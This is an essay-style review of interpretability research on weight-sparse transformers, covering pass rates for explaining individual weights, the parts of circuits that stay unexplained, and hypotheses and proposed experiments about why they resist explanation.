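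One weight in layer 6 of Gao and colleagues' model has a very simple rule, which is that the current token is `import` or `from`. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.00042. If we take the model's average loss on the test corpus, 2.34, as the starting point, the four losses are:

| Where the weight works | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | 2.34000 |
| Nowhere | 2.34042 |
| Only at `import` and `from` | 2.34000 |
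| Everywhere except `import` and `from` | 2.34042 |

The recovery is $1 - 0/0.00042 = 1$ and the inverse is $1 - 0.00042/0.00042 = 0$, so the score is 1. By contrast, for one weight in Drori's sparse model, the best rule is that the token is "would" or "could". Its recovery is 0.27 and its inverse is 0.73, so nearly three quarters of the weight's effect comes from tokens that the rule misses.

Recovery and inverse add up to 1 in both examples. They will add up to almost 1 whenever what the weight does at one token hardly affects the loss at others, because all of its effect then falls either where the rule is true or where it is false. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim introduce the inverse to catch rules that are too broad, but they acknowledge that a rule that is always true gets a perfect score on both measures. Catching rules that are too broad therefore depends on the limit of half the tokens.

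The limit keeps a rule from passing by random guessing, because a rule that was true for a random fraction $p$ of tokens would score about $p$, which is at most 0.5. But a rule can pass even if it is also true for many tokens where the weight makes no difference, since passing only requires it to be true for most of the tokens where the weight matters.

### How many weights pass

A rule could fit accidents of the text it came from, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim divided their text into 12 slices. They wrote and chose each rule on one slice and tested it on the others. This gives three pass rates:

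| Model | Same text | One new slice | Ten new slices (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

For the strict rate, a weight's average score over ten slices must be at least 0.75 and clearly higher than an uninterpretable weight would get by chance.

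The best comparison is between Drori's two models, because they share an architecture and training data. On one new slice, the sparse model has about twice as many interpretable weights as the dense one, and under the strict test it has more than six times as many. The gap widens because the scores of dense weights depend much more on the choice of text. Stable differences between weights account for 85–90% of the variation in their scores in the sparse models, but only 47% in Pythia-70m.

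This is good evidence that weight sparsity makes single weights easier to explain, but the exact rates are less certain. For Gao and colleagues' model, the standard error is 3.9 points in the first two columns and 1.7 in the third, which gives the strict rate. If these are ordinary standard errors for a proportion, the first two rates come from about 150 weights and the strict rate from about 440, so part of the drop from 35.3% to 15.0% may be due to a different sample.

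Other figures for the same work are higher. The workshop version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the results for one new slice. The abstract of the July paper gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of the three columns and may be left over from earlier runs. The strict rates are better to use because some weights pass on a single slice by luck.

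The paper also combines these rates with the zero weights and concludes that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation. This is true but not very informative, because most of those parameters are zeros. Of 1,000 weights in a model that is 99% sparse, about 990 are zero, and one or two of the other 10 are explained at the strict rate. Knowing that two neurons have no connection is useful, but everything the network computes goes through the non-zero weights, and most of those remain unexplained.

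### Weights that matter and still fail

The unexplained weights tend to be the less important ones. The effect of removing a single weight ranges from more than 0.001 to less than 0.000001, and the explained weights are concentrated at the upper end. Below 0.000001, the measurement is mostly noise.

About three quarters of the sparse models' most influential weights, those with an effect of at least 0.0001, fail the strict test, meaning they have no explanation that holds up on new text. In one sentence, the paper describes most of these weights as interpretable, which is inconsistent with its own numbers. The dense models have very few weights with effects this large, and the sample from Pythia-70m contains none.

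Weights with tiny individual effects may also matter more in combination. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied one neuron in Drori's sparse model that has 86 non-zero input weights. They analysed the 20 with the largest effects and left out the other 66, whose effects were too small to measure reliably. Removing any one of these 66 changes almost nothing, but the experiment does not show what removing all of them would do.

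Some weights may also have effects that their rules do not cover, even when the rules explain what the weights are useful for. A weight into the same neuron has the rule that the token is "as", with a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. A recovery above 1 means the model predicts better when the weight works only at "as" than when it works everywhere, so the weight does slight harm at other tokens. This harm could be noise, which the paper warns of when effects are very small, although it lists this weight among its strongest examples.

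Some connections in trained transformers are harmful. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series from Anthropic, describe one in a one-layer model. This indirect connection, which they call a virtual weight, affects how likely the model is to predict a certain token after "IN". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection only makes predictions worse.

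### Failures of the rule, not the weight

A weight can also stay unexplained because the method could not find or express the right rule. Most rules check a property of a single token, such as whether it is a digit, and even the longer ones rarely involve more than two or three neighbouring tokens. None tracks anything across the whole text, such as whether a string is still open.

A weight can seem unexplained because the rules tested are too limited. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quotation mark while the string is still open. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim allowed only rules about the current token, the best one scored −0.98 for this weight. When they also allowed rules about tokens up to eight positions back, the best score rose to 0.83. Even these rules would be too limited for a weight that depends on something twenty tokens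 earlier or on whether a phrase refers to a person. The strict rates are therefore closer to a lower bound on how many weights have a simple explanation.

Weights that pass and weights that fail can have similarly worded rules. Two neurons that detect quotation marks have good rules for most of their input weights. One exception, with the rule "inside double-quoted span", scores 0.00, yet a weight with a similar rule, about strings that come after an equals sign, scores 0.99.

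The results also depend on the language model that writes the rules. Pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points across four models, and stronger models found more good rules. The four networks ranked in the same order with every model, so the comparison between sparse and dense networks does not depend on the choice of model. But a stronger model might be able to explain some of the weights that remain unexplained.

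The text used to study Gao and colleagues' model is another possible problem. The model's training data is not public, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used CodeParrot, a public collection of Python code. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) labelled this model's neurons in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. They noted that existing Python datasets contain comments, names and strings with words the model never saw in training. These words made the text that activated a neuron most strongly hard to interpret, so the researchers simplified the data first. Such words could also hide good rules for some weights. The model's loss is much lower on CodeParrot (2.34) than on English stories (3.70), but this only shows that CodeParrot is a better choice than English.

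The paper does not settle whether some layers are harder to explain than others, because it samples evenly across the MLP layers but reports only one rate for each model. An early layer that mostly responds to single tokens might do much better on this test than a later one.

### What a neuron's label leaves out

Explaining weights can also reveal gaps in explanations of neurons. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model is active mainly on numbers and has only nine non-zero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that different weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits, which the label "detects digits" doesn't capture.

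Judging by its activations, the neuron with 86 inputs looks like a detector for verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". Of its 20 strongest inputs, only six respond to such verbs. Three others lower its activation on words like "thought" and "believed", seven respond to commas and full stops, and the rest have narrower roles. The label correctly describes when the neuron is most active but omits most of what determines its activation.

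This is consistent with the label being correct, since a neuron that detects one kind of verb has to exclude similar ones. But it suggests that many weights could remain unexplained even in a network where every neuron had a convincing label.

### An inventory from the circuits

The weight study gives rates but little information about what the unexplained parts have in common. Detailed work on circuits has identified several kinds of unexplained part, with few figures for how common they are. The last row of this table comes from Drori's replication, and the other rows come from Gao and colleagues.

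| What stays unexplained | Kind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts spread over several nodes | Feature | Noticed in circuits for harder tasks |
| Features whose strength carries information | Feature | Measured across the tasks |
| Attention keys that grow along the text | Component | Noticed |
| 48 neurons and 11 attention channels missing from the bracket diagram | Component | Counted, with partial tests of what they do |
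| Circuits with many outside connections | Task | Connections counted, difficulty only estimated |
| Important nodes that are active on most inputs | Component | Importance measured, lack of meaning noticed |

There is no figure for how often concepts spread over several nodes, and Gao and colleagues say only that it happens much less than in dense models. They also looked at a few randomly chosen residual channels and found them "somewhat interpretable". Such samples may understate how interpretable the model is, because the training procedure preserves some useless neurons.

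Neurons in this model can also represent two concepts, one with positive values and the other with negative values. Lin and colleagues describe a neuron that activates highest on the keyword `for` and lowest on the function `sorted`, and they label the high and low activations separately. This is a mild form of polysemanticity because the sign shows which concept is present, but someone who looked only at the highest activations would miss one of the two concepts. A language model generated the labels, and Lin and colleagues warn that they have not fully validated them.

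### Forcing features to be on or off

A feature that is simply on or off is easier to explain than one whose strength also matters. In their two-value test, Gao and colleagues replaced each node in a circuit with a step between a low value $\ell$ and a high value $r$:

$$\psi(x) = \begin{cases} \ell & \text{if } x < (\ell + r)/2 \\ r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To find starting values, they tried splitting the node's activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from the lowest to the highest. For each split, they set $\ell$ to the average of the activations below it and $r$ to the average of those above it, then kept the split that harmed performance least. They then trained the circuit while gradually replacing the node's ordinary output with the two-valued one. All the circuits started with the same task loss, so any increase shows how much a circuit depended on the strength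 of its features.

The results were mixed and noisy, but larger models with the same number of non-zero weights tended to do better.

A node can fail this test and still be easy to understand. One node in the bracket task has three levels, one each for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. It needs a longer description than an on/off feature, but the description is clear.

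A node can also pass the test without being fully explained. Suppose the three levels are 0, 1 and 2, and are equally common. If we divide them at 1.5, $\ell$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 2, so the node still separates nested lists from flat ones but no longer separates flat lists from text outside lists. That could be enough for the bracket task, because the model is always inside a list when it has to answer. The two-valued version would then pass even though it has lost a distinction that the full network may use elsewhere.

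### Keys that change with position

Many of the nodes that did not seem reducible to two values are attention keys. Gao and colleagues noticed that the values of some key channels grow steadily from the start of the text to the end, which makes a head attend more to recent tokens. This explains the channels' general purpose but not their exact values at each token.

Most of these models receive no direct information about a token's position in the text, so they have to compute it indirectly. In some earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues supplied each token's position through separate channels that the network could read but not change. The attention heads then had sparser activations and were easier to interpret.

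Drori found something similar in his circuit for question marks, where a key weakens as the sentence goes on. But the decline is only approximate, and he suspects that the real attention pattern is more complicated and that his account is incomplete. Nobody has counted how many heads in either set of models behave this way.

### The rest of the bracket circuit

The simplified diagram of the bracket circuit leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7. Together these have 1,217 connections, more than four times as many as the six channels in the explanation have.

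Gao and colleagues argue that these parts are redundant. For example, the attention block in layer 3 seems mainly to amplify the depth signal from layer 2. To check this, they replaced what layer 3 writes to the depth channel with a linear function of what layer 2 writes there. This raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set layer 3's contribution to zero, so amplification accounts for about 82% of the effect. In a similar test on the final MLP, a linear replacement raised the loss by 0.000058, compared with 0.000269 for zeroing, so it accounts for about 78% of the effect.

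These results are fairly good for such simple replacements, and it seems reasonable to leave the parts out of a diagram meant to show the main algorithm. But about a fifth of the effect remains unexplained in each case. This remainder may have nothing to do with brackets, because the tests used all kinds of code, but the explanation of the network is still incomplete without it.

Gao and colleagues warn that treating several nodes as one and rescaling the result can hide superposition if researchers don't check that the nodes are redundant.

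### Circuits that are hard to find without a task

Some circuits may be very hard to find, even if researchers can explain them once found. Gao and colleagues think this is likely for the bracket circuit and possible for the one that tracks a variable's type. The seven attention channels in the variable-type circuit have 100 connections to the rest of the network. Someone who started from one of these channels and knew nothing about variable types would have to work out which few connections belong together.

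The number of connections is exact, but the difficulty is a guess because Gao and colleagues did not test it on anyone. They explained the circuits for only three of their 20 tasks by hand. Pruning found the circuits for the other 17, but they remain unexplained.

### Important nodes that are almost always active

The important nodes missing from Drori's circuits often had no obvious meaning, and he suspects that they act much like constants. He found such nodes both when he replaced nodes with zeros and when he replaced them with their averages. His explanation fits the second case less well, because replacing a constant node with its average should do no damage. Either these nodes carry information that varies with the input, or they are constant during the task at a level different from their average over ordinary text. Fixing each one at its average over the task's prompts would help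 to distinguish the two, since this should be harmless only if the node is constant there.

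## Why those parts resist

Gao and colleagues suggest several reasons why their networks do not separate completely. Training may favour sharing nodes between a few concepts, the networks may be too narrow, or sparse weights may not be enough without another constraint. Capable models may also do some things in ways that have no simple description. Two other explanations fit the evidence. Complexity may move from what a constraint limits to what it leaves free, and some unexplained parts may be by-products of training or testing.

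### When overlap reduces error

Suppose a network must store three features in two dimensions. It can store two exactly and drop the third, or store all three as the overlapping arrows in Shi and colleagues' example, 120 degrees apart. Let each feature independently take the value 1 (active) with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise.

If the network drops the third feature, its estimate of that feature is always 0. The squared error is 1 whenever the feature is active, so the expected squared error is $p$.

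Overlap causes no error when at most one feature is active. Exactly two are active with probability $3p^2(1-p)$. The network then reads each of them as 0.5 instead of 1, which gives a total squared error of 0.5. All three are active with probability $p^3$, and the network then reads them all as 0, an error of 3. The expected error is therefore

$$1.5p^2(1-p) + 3p^3$$

At $p = 0.05$ this is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for dropping a feature. Overlap remains better until $p$ reaches about 0.46. If the network always outputs the dropped feature's average, $p$, instead of 0, the error from dropping it falls to $p(1-p)$, and overlap is better only when $p$ is below a third. Most features of text are presumably much rarer than that.

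The calculation assumes that the network cannot add a third dimension. A weight-sparse network can add channels without adding weights, so the number of weights matters more:

| Arrangement | Channels | Weights to write and read | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel per feature | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Three arrows, 120 degrees apart | 2 | 10 | $1.5p^2(1-p) + 3p^3$ |
| Two features share a channel, with opposite signs | 2 | 6 | $2p^2$ |

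Under a limit on weights, the three arrows are less accurate than separate channels and use more weights. But two features with opposite signs can share a channel without using extra weights. If overlap survives in weight-sparse networks, we should expect much of it to take this form. Lin and colleagues describe one example, a neuron that is high on `for` and low on `sorted`, though one neuron is not much evidence.

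Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that a little sharing is worthwhile however wide the network is. This could happen if sharing saves weights. Suppose five later neurons respond to any opening quotation mark, single or double. If each type has its own channel, the network needs two weights to write and ten to read. If both types write to a common channel, and also to another channel that distinguishes them by sign, it needs four weights to write and only five to read the common channel. (Both counts leave out whatever reads the type.)

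The shared channel in this example is easy to label because people already have the concept of a quotation mark. If two concepts had the same consequences but no common name, a shared channel would be just as efficient, but we would probably call the channel polysemantic.

If concepts share nodes only because the network lacks room, sharing should disappear as networks get wider. If sharing saves weights, some should remain at any width, mainly between concepts that later parts of the network use in similar ways. Finding that the concepts sharing a node have no common uses would count against the weight-saving explanation.

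### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues tested what happens when a trained layer with known sparse parts is compressed into fewer neurons. They took the middle MLP layer of their main Sparse Transformer, which has 8,192 neurons and keeps eight active per token, and trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons only to match its outputs, not to predict text. After 50,000 steps, the dense MLP's normalised squared error was 0.078. A transcoder with 8,192 entries had reached 0.01 on the same layer, so compression lost some accuracy.

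To see where each sparse neuron had gone, they took the tokens on which it was active and averaged the activation of every dense neuron over them. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total. They also did the reverse and found that about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the total for each dense neuron. The four largest contributors to one dense neuron had nothing obvious in common:

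- one makes body parts more likely after "own"
- one makes verbs more likely after "they"
- one makes "again" or "in" more likely after "together"
- one makes expressions of time more likely after "upon"

The figure of 150 mostly follows from the figure of 20. There are eight sparse neurons for every dense one, so if each sparse neuron uses 20 dense neurons, each dense neuron is used by about 160 sparse ones on average. The figure of 20 is more informative, because a sparse neuron spread evenly over the dense layer would need about 820 neurons to reach 80%.

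The dense neurons' weights also reflect the mixture. For each dense neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weight vectors of the sparse neurons, with those that contributed more to the dense neuron counting more. The cosine similarity between this average and the dense neuron's weights was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled neurons. So a polysemantic neuron's weights are partly predictable from what it mixes, but the average accounts for only about 36% of the squared length of its weight vector.

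Sparse neurons that are often active together used more similar sets of dense neurons than those that rarely are. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between their patterns was 0.29, compared with 0.44 for neurons rarely active together. This seems to conflict with the error calculation, because overlap does the most harm when features are active together, so such features should overlap least.

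This conflict may only be apparent, because two features can use the same 20 neurons without interfering if their directions are at right angles. Part of the similarity may also come from the measure. When one sparse neuron of such a pair is active, the other is active more often than usual, so it contributes to the same averages.

The experiment shows that a dense layer can imitate a much wider sparse one by mixing the sparse layer's parts in a structured way. But some mixing was inevitable, because 8,192 neurons had to fit into 1,024. The experiment does not show that dense networks trained on text are compressed versions of sparse ones.

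### Computing with shared neurons

Sharing can also save neurons when a network computes something, not only when it stores features. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues study this in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024). A small example shows how it can work. Suppose there are four features, A, B, C and D, and the network has to detect each of the six possible pairs. With one neuron per pair, this takes six neurons. Four are enough if each neuron adds up three of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU:

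| Active features | Neuron 1 (B, C, D) | Neuron 2 (A, C, D) | Neuron 3 (A, B, D) | Neuron 4 (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C and D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

To detect A and B, a later part of the network adds neurons 3 and 4, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. The result is 1 when A and B are the active pair and 0 for any other pair. The other five detectors work the same way.

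As with storage, the scheme fails when too many features are active. If A, B and C are all active, the detector for A and B gives 2 instead of 1, and the detector for A and D gives 1 although D is not active.

Neuron 1 is active exactly when at least two of B, C and D are. But the network uses its output only as part of three different detectors, so describing the neurons one at a time would not explain what the layer does.

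Both kinds of sparsity discourage this arrangement. It needs 12 weights into the four neurons and 12 out, whereas one neuron per pair needs 12 in and 6 out. It also activates two neurons for each pair instead of one. If such computations are common in networks with strict limits on both weights and active neurons, something else must favor them, such as a shortage of neurons.

### More room

Gao and colleagues trained sparse networks thousands of channels wide, while typical sparse autoencoders have millions of entries. They suggest that networks closer to the autoencoders' width might separate the concepts that are still mixed. Their results so far offer some support for this, since adding neurons and channels without adding non-zero weights made circuits smaller and nodes easier to reduce to two values.

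Width alone does not seem to be enough. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense network with as many neurons as their main sparse model, but its neurons were only slightly easier to describe than those of a much narrower dense network. Extra neurons help mainly when the training procedure favors using them separately.

The network may also leave some of the extra capacity unused. In the widest Sparse Transformer, 22.9% of neurons were dead when eight were kept active, and 15.7% were still dead when 16 were.

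A direct test at the width of a large sparse autoencoder is not yet practical. Going from 2,048 channels to a million, with neurons in proportion, would multiply the number of entries in each weight matrix by almost 240,000, and the current procedure computes an update for every entry. But smaller increases in width could show a trend. If a lack of room is the problem, the number of mixed nodes should keep falling as width increases at a fixed number of non-zero weights. If it levelled off while the network still had plenty of usable neurons left, we would need another explanation.

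### Another kind of sparsity

Sparse weights may be a useful constraint, but a network may need others too. This criticism is milder than the argument that sparsity forces a network into the wrong categories. Gao and colleagues suggest adding experts, so that only some blocks of the network run for each token.

They found that sparse weights let networks have more neurons active at once before features became polysemantic. By analogy, they argue that using only a few experts per token might let a network have more non-zero weights before it starts to compute in superposition. For example, a network with 64 experts of a million non-zero weights each would have 64 million in total, but if it ran two experts per token, each prediction would use only two million of them.

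The experiments support the claim about active neurons, but the claim about experts is a conjecture. Korznikov and colleagues report that the active units in existing mixtures of experts are still polysemantic, which gives some reason to doubt it. However, those experts have dense weights, so this result does not test the combination that Gao and colleagues propose.

A fair test would compare two weight-sparse networks, one with experts and one without, that have the same loss and use the same number of non-zero weights per token. If both had the same number of mixed nodes, experts would probably not be the missing constraint. Constraints can also be too strict. In the networks of Gao and colleagues, a mild limit on active neurons improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but a strict one made it worse.

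### Complexity that moves elsewhere

SoLU shrinks small activations, but the normalisation after it could enlarge them again. Other constraints could have similar loopholes. A network needs a certain amount of machinery to predict text well, so if a constraint limits one kind, training may lead the network to use more of another.

Gao and colleagues' two-value test gives some noisy evidence of this. Among networks of the same total size, sparser ones had smaller circuits but relied more on the exact strength of their activations.

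These parts may resist because of the limit on weights. A network that closes brackets has to represent whether the text is outside a list, inside a flat list or inside a nested one. It can use one channel with three levels, or two channels that are each on or off. If four later neurons need this information, the single channel takes five weights, one to write and four to read, while the two channels take ten. A strict limit on weights therefore favours the single channel, whose three levels are harder to reduce to two values.

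The result could also be partly an artefact of the test. To restore performance, the procedure trains two values for each node in a circuit, so a larger circuit has more values to adjust.

Taken strictly, this explanation implies that a network with a given loss has a fixed amount of complexity that can only move around. That is hard to reconcile with the effect of greater width, which improved the loss, circuit size and the two-value test together. The complexity may, however, have moved into the wiring diagram, where specifying the location of each non-zero weight takes about 8.1 bits if 1 weight in 100 is non-zero and about 11.4 bits if 1 in 1,000 is. If it did, the network is still easier to understand, because people can trace connections more easily than they can untangle a polysemantic neuron.

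Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give a formal version of this trade-off. They divide the length of an explanation into two costs. Representation complexity, $L^{\text{rep}}$, is the cost of describing the wiring and what each part computes. Interpretation complexity, $L^{\text{int}}$, is the cost of relating the parts to human concepts. If we rewrite a network $M$ as $M'$, with simpler wiring or parts but the same behaviour, the whole explanation gets no longer only if

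$$L^{\text{rep}}(M) - L^{\text{rep}}(M') \;\ge\; L^{\text{int}}(M') - L^{\text{int}}(M)$$

If rewriting a network saves 100 bits in describing its wiring but leaves parts that take 150 more bits to explain, the whole explanation gets 50 bits longer. Sparse training produces a new network instead of rewriting an old one, but explaining it still means describing both the wiring and the parts. Circuit size measures only part of the length of the wiring description.

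Gauderis and colleagues think that compressing a network often makes it easier to interpret, since compression methods have tended to produce interpretable parts. They also show that compression is guaranteed to help if the complexity measure always ranks more interpretable networks as simpler. This result does not help much in practice, because finding such a measure is the hard part.

If simplicity constraints mostly move complexity rather than remove it, tightening one at a fixed loss should make something else harder to explain, such as attention patterns or the strength of features. A constraint that made all of these easier to explain at the same loss and total size would be strong evidence against this hypothesis.

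### By-products of training and testing

Some of the unexplained parts may do nothing useful and survive only because Gao and colleagues required every neuron to keep at least four non-zero weights. If this is a major cause, unexplained weights should be concentrated in neurons with only four non-zero weights, and networks trained without the requirement should have fewer unexplained weights.

Dropping the rule could produce more dead neurons. Gao and colleagues report that their networks have many dead neurons even with the rule, which wastes some of the capacity that extra width is supposed to provide. They hope better ways of restarting dead neurons will help.

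The way training reaches sparsity may matter too. The networks start dense, so a concept can spread over many nodes before the limit becomes strict, and the surviving connections may reflect this early arrangement. Gao and colleagues found that networks can reach a similar final loss when L0 falls within the first few steps. If the early dense phase causes the remaining mixing, a simple test should find less of it in these networks.

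Longer training is unlikely to solve the problem. More training data generally made circuits larger, whereas it should have made them smaller if training had ended too early. This evidence is not conclusive, because networks that train on more data may also learn more complicated ways of doing the same tasks.

For weights with tiny effects, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* suggests that the effects may be too faint for a language model to recognise a pattern. Weights may also fail because the range of rules is too narrow. Trying more rules of the same kind would probably not help, because the pass rates for sparse models stopped rising at about 100 candidates per weight. Allowing rules that refer to the syntax of a program or to the output of a probe (a small classifier trained on a network's activations) might help. If many more weights passed with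 these richer rules, part of the apparent resistance would have come from the test.

### When there may be no short description

The most pessimistic possibility that Gao and colleagues mention is that more capable models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, wider networks and better constraints would not help.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the opposite view as a conjecture, which they call explanatory optimism. Some of the concepts that a network uses may be new to people, who could still learn them from a good explanation. Others may be impossible to translate into human terms at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts. The conjecture has two versions:

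- In the strong version, people can understand everything that is important for the network's behaviour, given enough time and aids such as external memory.
- In the weak version, they can understand most of the important behaviour.

Both versions apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They offer no argument that either version is true. They say the conjecture must hold for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, and ask other researchers to formalise and prove it.

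Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account of how networks generalise gives some reason for optimism. A network can do well on new data only by exploiting regularities, and regularities make short descriptions possible. But a short description need not be clear. A compressed computer file, to use their example, is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

A behaviour can also have a long description made of simple parts. For example, the millions of entries in Gao and colleagues' bigram table may have no short summary, but each one is easy to understand. We should therefore distinguish behaviour that takes too long to describe from behaviour that uses alien concepts. Automated tools could help a great deal with long descriptions, but they would not make an alien concept understandable.

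Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that every function a computer can calculate efficiently splits into simpler functions of only a few variables each, with the number of pieces growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This is encouraging for sparse training because it means that sparse wiring exists in principle. But a billion two-input logic gates could satisfy the theorem, and a list of them would explain very little.

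They also treat the failure to find a simpler arrangement as a sign that a network's parts have no simpler interpretation, but in practice this is a weak sign. Finding a short description proves that one exists, but a search that fails may have missed one. In the work of Gao and colleagues, the early rounds of pruning found much larger circuits than the later ones did, although the networks had not changed.

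Alien concepts seem unlikely to explain the resistant parts of the networks studied so far. A small model that learned from simple Python code and counts brackets by taking an average probably does not use ideas beyond human understanding. Such concepts may be a more serious problem in frontier models. If so, the share of behaviour that we cannot explain should grow with capability, even as tools and training methods improve. If researchers instead kept explaining harder behaviours without needing much longer explanations, that would be evidence against this view.

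### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Most of these explanations are compatible. Overlap reduces error because the network has limited capacity, and dead neurons reduce that capacity further. A single constraint could push complexity elsewhere, and a better combination of constraints could prevent this. The explanations conflict mainly over what would still resist decomposition in a wide, well-trained network with every promising constraint applied.

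Korznikov and colleagues distilled 8,192 sparse neurons into 1,024 dense ones. Repeating the experiment with 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 dense neurons, both with and without a limit on how many can be active, would help show whether mixing comes from a lack of room or from the missing limit. If a lack of room is the whole problem, mixing should disappear at 8,192 neurons even without the limit. If it disappears only with the limit, the limit matters more. The second result is more likely, because width has a weak effect on dense language models.

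Researchers could also start from a mechanism known to be simple. Tracr, for example, turns short programs into transformers. Researchers could train weight-sparse networks to copy the behaviour of such a transformer and see which parts remain hard to explain. The task would certainly have a short description, so the lack of one could not be why those parts resist explanation. They could then vary the width, the number of non-zero weights and the rule that keeps four weights alive, to see which change makes the unexplained parts disappear.

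To test whether the unexplained weights are by-products, researchers could zero out all the weights whose effects are too small to measure individually, and do so in a single step. If the loss hardly changed, most of these weights would not need an explanation. If it rose sharply, the network must be spreading some of its computation over many weights that each do very little, and explaining them one at a time would not be enough.
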